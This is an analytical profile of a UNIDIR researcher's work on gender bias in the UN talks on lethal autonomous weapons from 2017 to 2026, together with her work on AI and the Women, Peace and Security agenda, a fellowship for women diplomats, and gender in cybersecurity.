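Mohan wrote critically about the talks in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) while at ORF, and at UNIDIR she has briefed the delegates. Governments have argued most directly in these talks over whether a text on weapons should mention gender bias. They have accepted general wording about bias several times, but keeping the word "gender" in the text has been much harder.

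### How gender entered the talks

In 2017 and 2018, delegates discussed gender perspectives and the balance of men and women in delegations, according to the factsheet Mohan and Cho wrote for UNIDIR. They began discussing bias in data and algorithms in 2019. A draft of that year's report included a paragraph warning that the technology could worsen racial and gender discrimination, but the next version did not. South Africa and Canada asked why, without success.

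The dispute became public in August 2021, when the group's chair circulated a paper of possible recommendations. The paper said that data sets can perpetuate or amplify "social biases, including gender and racial bias", and that this affects compliance with international law. *Disrupting denialism* (Acheson, 2021) lists 13 states that supported the passage, including Argentina, Austria, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa. Panama said the harm was not theoretical. Palestine argued that people wronged by biased data elsewhere may be able to seek justice, but someone killed because of it cannot.

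India, Russia and the United States opposed the passage, saying there was too little information and the group needed to discuss it further. India added that correct programming could remove any bias from a data set. Seven other states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, accepted that data bias might be a concern in some circumstances but wanted more study and softer wording. Palestine asked whether the states waiting for studies would stop developing the weapons in the meantime. Acheson calls the objections a tactic to buy time, but Acheson campaigns for a ban and is not a neutral judge of the objectors' motives.

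The chair claimed only that data sets *can* carry bias, and the civilian evidence was enough to support that, although the objectors were right that little research existed on military systems. Chandler, who was then finishing her UNIDIR report, made a similar case in *AI is Often Biased* (2021), a Global Observatory article reprinted by the Khaleej Times. She accepted that military AI needed more research but said this was no excuse for ignoring the risk. India's argument is weaker, since even accurate data can carry soldiers' assumptions, as in Chandler's Afghan example.

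It is less clear how much of the passage survived. Blanchard and Bruun cite the group's 2021 report as an example of states raising concerns about bias, but they also write that the outcome documents of such meetings do not reflect the issue. Even a paragraph on women's participation met resistance at the treaty's Review Conference in December 2021. Russia proposed a weaker version, which Panama accepted, but a few hours later Russia asked to delete the paragraph altogether, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 11* (2021).

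Mohan and Cho write that gender bias stayed on the agenda in 2022 and 2023 but was missing from the final documents. The documents did leave out gender, but the 2023 report encouraged states to reduce "unintended bias" in AI. The Philippines had asked for a clear reference to race and gender, and Canada had wanted to add ethnicity, age and disability, but the final text included none of these.

### Her case for leaving the GGE

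Mohan wrote about the lack of progress in a January 2023 article for ORF. She called the talks a catch-22 because states cannot regulate LAWS without discussing them, but endless discussion has become a way to avoid regulating them.

She blamed the group's structure. Because it works by consensus, a country that is developing or selling the weapons can hold up the rest. She thought the group was able to adopt its 11 guiding principles in 2019 because they contained nothing that anyone objected to. Mohan also argued that most delegates are diplomats with a general idea of the technology, and that they keep returning to the same technical and legal questions without organised help in answering them.

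Mohan proposed moving the talks to another forum. States had done this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same convention failed. She suggested a process led by civil society or by a single state, or a conference under the UN General Assembly like the one that produced the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The United States and others reply that the GGE has a unique mix of diplomatic, military, legal and technical expertise. This answers her second complaint better than her first, because expertise does not stop one state from blocking a text. The larger problem with her proposal is that the states building LAWS might not join the treaty. Russia and the United States stayed out of both the landmine and the cluster munitions treaties, and a LAWS treaty without the states building the weapons would have to work mainly through stigma. Mohan does not consider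 this drawback. She also does not mention gender or bias in the article, although her brief on the subject came out seven months later.

### The 2024 working paper and her side event

A working paper called *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons* brought gender back into the talks in March 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists six sponsors: Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. Blanchard and Bruun name nine, adding Austria, Belgium and Uruguay, and UNIDIR counts ten. The counts differ most likely because more states signed on later. Bode's *Falling under the radar* (2024) describes the session as the group's most substantive discussion of bias up to then.

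UNIDIR's research seems to have reached the paper's sponsors. Blanchard and Bruun quote passages from the paper about "examples of gender and racial biases in AI" and how "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities", and both phrases appear in Chandler's 2021 article. This is the clearest sign of UNIDIR's gender work in a text by states, though it points to Chandler's work rather than Mohan's.

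The debate that followed was partly about what the word "bias" means. In one sense, which Blanchard and Bruun call neutral, a system is biased if it is skewed towards anything, and engineers may want that. For example, a self-driving car trained in London will do better there. In the other sense, bias means treating some groups unfairly. Delegates, including those of the United States, South Korea and Austria, discussed whether bias is always unwanted or unintended. A state using the neutral sense can object to a promise to remove bias without defending discrimination. The United States, which had opposed the 2021 wording, had by then promised in its own weapons policy to take deliberate steps against "unintended bias".

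Mohan spoke at a UNIDIR side event during that session, on 6 March 2024. Her slides, *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI* (Mohan, 2024), divide remedies for bias into two groups. Substantive remedies, which change the system or the rules around it, mostly repeat proposals from her 2023 brief, such as better data and gender training. Participatory remedies change who does the work. Mohan wanted technology companies to hire, keep and promote a wider range of people, armed forces to move away from "militarised masculinities", governments to send more women to negotiations, and universities to support more women in AI research.

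The division is useful because a government can do either without the other. A delegation could reach gender balance and still oppose any reference to bias, and an all-male team could run a good audit. The two also need different evidence. Error rates can show whether better data has helped, but they reveal little about whether women have a fair share in decisions. That share is worth having whatever its effect on the software. Bode makes a similar argument to Mohan's, that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, so technical solutions are not enough.

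The slides also point to work outside the GGE that delegates could use, including UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics and a 2021 technical report on bias from the standards body ISO. These were written for AI in general, so although they could save the group some effort on methods, they don't settle what error rate is tolerable in a weapon.

UNIDIR held a second event that August, where it launched Mohan and Cho's factsheet. Cho (2024), in *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence*, presented it as a continuation of the working paper and the March event. In June, between the two events, Mohan gave a 14-minute audio interview to UN News. The short accompanying text, Gaur's *‘Gender bias in AI’ impacts technology use on the battlefield*, gives only her general warning that bias affects how armed forces use the technology.

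### The missed deadline of 2026

By August 2025, when Mohan appeared on Carnegie India's podcast, the talks had stalled over definitions, the human role in using the weapons, and whether rules should be voluntary or binding. According to the episode notes by Bhatt and Mohan, she cited UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a binding instrument by 2026. She herself emphasized national AI strategies, measures to build confidence between states, and the involvement of people outside government as ways to make progress possible. The notes do not repeat her 2023 proposal to leave the GGE.

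She separated the risks of military AI into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. The first group includes biased data, attacks on the system, and users who trust it too much or too little. The second includes escalation after a miscalculation. She also argued for legal and ethical checks over a weapon's whole life, from design to decommissioning. This matters particularly for bias, because developers have already chosen the data by the time a commander switches on the weapon.

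The chair's December 2025 draft, the GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), still had some of this. It mentioned "bias in data sets" and applied responsibility for the weapons across their "entire life cycle". It also asked states to prevent and mitigate a different problem, automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

The group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its final report describes what LAWS are, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The report no longer refers to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers only the law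 of armed conflict instead of all international law.

Human Rights Watch does not say whether the wording on biased data stayed in the text. The other cuts weaken Mohan's case either way, because developers can do most about bias during design and development, explainability was the subject of her first ORF study, and a text limited to the law of armed conflict leaves out the rules against discrimination in human rights law.

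On 21 November, the convention's members responded to the report by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit themselves to binding rules, although Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to start by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would view it less favourably.

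The outcome supports Mohan's 2023 diagnosis of the consensus rule. It gives less support to her remedy, since the states that softened the November text could ignore a treaty made elsewhere. Bias also had little visibility in the group's last year. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists side events on procurement, human control and investors, among other subjects, but none with gender or bias in its title. SIPRI (2025) held one on bias and the law the year before.

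### AI and the Women, Peace and Security agenda

Mohan has also tried to bring AI into existing policy on gender. *Artificial Intelligence and the Women, Peace and Security Agenda* (Mohan, 2025) is a factsheet for the 25th anniversary of Resolution 1325. It considers how AI could help or hinder each of the agenda's four pillars: women's participation in peace and security, the protection of women and girls, the prevention of violence against them, and relief and recovery that meet their needs.

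The same use of AI often has both benefits and risks. AI might detect rising tension early enough to prevent violence, but warning systems have misled people before, and software may lack local context. Drones could deliver supplies for women, which aid agencies tend to put last, but aid systems may miss groups that are left out of their data. Mediators could rehearse with simulations, but these may oversimplify a conflict or lose its cultural nuances. Digital tools in local languages could help women's groups, but many women lack internet access, and harassers have used deepfakes against women who defend human rights.

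Mohan gives more evidence for the obstacles than for the opportunities. For the opportunities, she mostly describes what AI can do and gives no results. Some of the obstacles have already occurred, such as recruitment software that passed over women and medical algorithms that denied people care, but those cases come from civilian life in peacetime.

The factsheet's most original part is its count of national action plans that refer to technologies such as cybersecurity and AI. By December 2024, more than 110 countries had adopted nearly 200 plans, but only 15 of the plans contained such references. Most of these references concern online abuse, unequal access to technology or cybersecurity. Just a few plans mention AI, mainly in connection with the risk of bias.

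The figure of 15 may somewhat understate how much attention governments pay to AI. The total includes successive plans by the same country, and many of the older ones date from before AI was a common subject in security policy. The share of countries whose current plan mentions AI would be a better measure, but Mohan does not give it. Even so, the gap is large enough to support her main recommendation, that governments write AI into their plans, bring specialists on women and peace into discussions of AI, and bring AI specialists into discussions of women and peace.

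### The Women in AI Fellowship

UNIDIR's main response to the shortage of women in the negotiations is a week-long training programme in Geneva. Only one in three diplomats accredited to arms control and disarmament forums is a woman, according to UNIDIR's *Women in AI fellowship*. The programme aims to give women diplomats enough technical, legal and political knowledge to take part in talks on AI and security. In 2023, Mohan complained about diplomats who knew little about the technology. The programme also addresses that problem, but only among women.

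| Year | Dates | Applicants | Applicants' countries | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27–31 May | 102 | 56 | 31 |
| 2025 | 7–13 April | 262 | 90 | 33 |
| 2026 | 8–12 June | more than 200 | 100 | 33 |

The lessons cover how AI works and where it fails, its uses in security, the state of international negotiations, and the link between gender and military AI. In the first year, bias came up in every session (UNIDIR, 2024), and the fellows visited AI researchers at the technical university in Lausanne. Later groups went to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. All three groups watched and discussed a Netflix documentary about "killer robots" and met Nakamitsu. The 2026 programme added exercises in which the fellows worked through problems in governing military AI (UNIDIR, 2026).

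Applications more than doubled in the second year, when about one applicant in eight got a place. UNIDIR calls the 2026 applicants its most diverse group so far, referring to the countries they come from. The reported total of "over 200" suggests that applications did not rise again.

There is very little evidence of what the training achieves. UNIDIR's reports on all three years rely on what fellows said at the end of the week. They liked the range of views and the contacts they made, and in UNIDIR's *Working towards more representative, more effective AI governance* (2025) they said the course filled real gaps in knowledge, especially for regions where AI is still new. People tend to give favourable feedback when they have just finished a free course in Geneva. UNIDIR has not published tests of what fellows learnt, or figures on how many later joined a delegation, spoke in the GGE or worked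 on a national policy. The programme turns away far more diplomats than it takes, so UNIDIR could fairly cheaply follow both groups for a few years and compare them. The comparison would be imperfect, since UNIDIR picks the candidates it thinks strongest.

Most of the money comes from governments, including Canada, Germany and Ireland, which also sponsored the 2024 working paper on bias. Microsoft, which as a technology company has an interest in how governments regulate AI, became a donor in 2026. UNIDIR does not say whether donors influence the lessons.

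It is reasonable to credit Mohan with a leading role in the programme, but not with the programme as a whole or any particular session. She presented it to delegates at the March 2024 side event, two months before the first course, and invited states to nominate candidates. According to her biography in a 2026 UNIDIR publication, she "spearheads" training programmes that include the fellowship. However, people usually supply such biographies themselves, and UNIDIR's own reports on the three courses do not name her.

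According to UNIDIR's staff profile, she has also led training for officials from more than 75 countries. The fellowship could account for much of that number if few countries took part in more than one year, since the three groups of fellows had about 95 places in total, counting one per country per year. UNIDIR does not list the countries or say which courses it counted.

### Gender and cybersecurity

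That biography appears in *Mainstreaming Gender in Cybersecurity* (Pytlak, Steinbrecher and colleagues, 2026), a guide to good practice that UNIDIR produced with the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. Mohan is the last of its five listed authors. The guide draws on five online workshops, which 89 practitioners attended in September and October 2025, as well as an anonymous survey and published research. Canada's foreign ministry paid for the work.

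The guide starts from the observation that cyber incidents affect people differently. Women and girls face more online harassment and are more exposed to the effects of data breaches and internet shutdowns, while men and boys have more often been drawn into online radicalisation. Its four chapters cover these threats, international law, national policy and training. It also distinguishes a "substantive" view, which concerns the harm itself, from a "participatory" view, which concerns who makes the decisions. Mohan had used the same terms in her 2024 slides, but the guide has five authors, so it is unclear who introduced the terms.

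Its recommendations have the same limits as those of the 2021 workshop report. The practitioners spoke anonymously, and "good practice" means what they found useful, which an evaluation might not confirm. Pytlak and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their recommendations as ideas to consider.

UNIDIR's *Launching the compendium of good practices on mainstreaming gender in cybersecurity* (2026) lists Mohan among the speakers at the guide's launch, which the two institutes held at UN headquarters in New York on 22 July 2026. The launch took place alongside the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity, so the audience included the governments that the guide is meant for. Both the guide and the event notice still list her as an Associate Researcher, which suggests that her promotion came after mid-June or that UNIDIR was slow to update her title. The launch is her only 2026 talk that is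 easy to trace.
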